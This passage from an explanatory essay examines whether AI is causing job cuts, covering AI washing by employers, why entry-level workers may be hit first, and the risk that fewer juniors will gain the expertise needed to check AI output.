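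Employers may have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Investors will probably prefer to hear that a company has automated work than that it hired too many people. Critics call this exaggeration AI washing. Companies that sell AI have a further motive, since saying they have automated their own jobs advertises their product. Other employers may avoid mentioning AI because they fear a backlash, so the count of job cuts attributed to AI could also be too low.

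Amazon's job cuts show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether AI is the cause. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* reports that the company cut 16,000 jobs early in 2026, bringing the total to more than 30,000 since October 2025. The cuts coincided with a push into AI, but Amazon said it was reducing bureaucracy. Both could be reasons, and a firm that spends heavily on AI might also cut staff to pay for it.

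Checking a firm's claim that AI replaced some of its workers requires knowing whether an AI system now does their work, and whether the firm later rehired or sent the work abroad. Commonwealth Bank's claim failed this kind of check within weeks, but few employers publish enough information for anyone to check their claims.

### Why would beginners be affected first?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models replace codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, courses and written procedures. New graduates offer mostly this kind of knowledge. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which is harder for models to learn because less of it is written down. A new analyst at a bank may know how to build a valuation, while a senior analyst also knows which of the client's figures to distrust.

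To test the idea, they scored occupations on codified knowledge, based mainly on the education a job requires, and on tacit knowledge, based mainly on required experience and on-the-job training. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for beginners is no longer significant after adjusting for the share of graduates, so the slower growth could be due to AI or to some other problem in graduates' jobs. The result for experienced workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

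In occupations with few graduates, the employment gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30, perhaps because experience protects people less in jobs where there isn't much to learn after the first year. Poorer teaching during the pandemic can't easily explain this gap, since these jobs don't need a degree.

Interest rates don't readily explain why employment losses would be concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI, or why they would shrink steadily with workers' age. But Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell about equally between 2022 and August 2025, and that the junior ones stabilised sooner. If models mainly replaced beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further. Firms advertise jobs they never fill, so this isn't decisive, but it is the best evidence against the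 book-knowledge explanation.

Some of the fall in hiring probably has a simpler explanation. A firm that needs less labour can leave vacancies unfilled, which costs nothing and upsets none of its current staff. It may do this without having any view on whether models do junior work better than senior work.

Employment of young customer-service workers has dropped, although in earlier experiments the least experienced customer-support workers gained the most from an AI assistant. Those gains could make firms want more beginners, but if an assistant lets a newcomer handle 30% more problems an hour, a firm with a fixed number of problems needs fewer newcomers.

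### Who will be able to check AI's work?

Even if models can do everything a beginner does, firms still have a reason to employ beginners, because some of them become experts. People build expertise by doing routine work, making mistakes and learning what a good result looks like. If machines take over the routine work, fewer people will acquire the judgement needed to check the machines, a danger that Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop". Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist quoted by EconoTimes, asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared.

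A single firm has little reason to train beginners if an agent can do their routine work for less. Suppose a beginner costs $90,000 a year and does routine work worth $70,000, so a year of training costs the firm $20,000. If an agent can do the same work for $10,000, the beginner's output is worth only $10,000, and the year of training costs $80,000. A competitor can then hire the trained worker without having paid for the training, so each firm would prefer that others do it.

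The damage would also take a long time to appear. If firms permanently hired 20% fewer 22-year-olds in the same example occupation, with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, the number of people with at least ten years' experience wouldn't change for ten years. After that it would fall by about 0.6% a year. Firms would therefore see little sign of a shortage before the late 2030s, and new hires would then need another ten years to gain that much experience.

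This worry would no longer apply if models learned to check work reliably within the decade. They are not close to that today, as shown by the AI judges that approved fake designs and unauthorised offers, but the field is changing quickly. Beginners may also learn faster with AI. Customer-support workers kept much of their improvement when their AI assistant went offline, and Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the path to expertise.

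Faster learning on routine cases may not produce people who can catch a model's mistakes. Rijo (2026), in *Paper cites Stanford data*, describes a paper in which Nolan Lovett argues that using AI in entry-level work may prevent people from developing the deep judgement they will later need. A beginner who accepts a good suggestion gets the right answer without working out why the alternatives were wrong. Firms could deal with this by having beginners attempt some work before they see the model's version, or by asking them to find mistakes planted in the model's work. That would slow the work, and firms would be paying for a skill they may not need for ten years.
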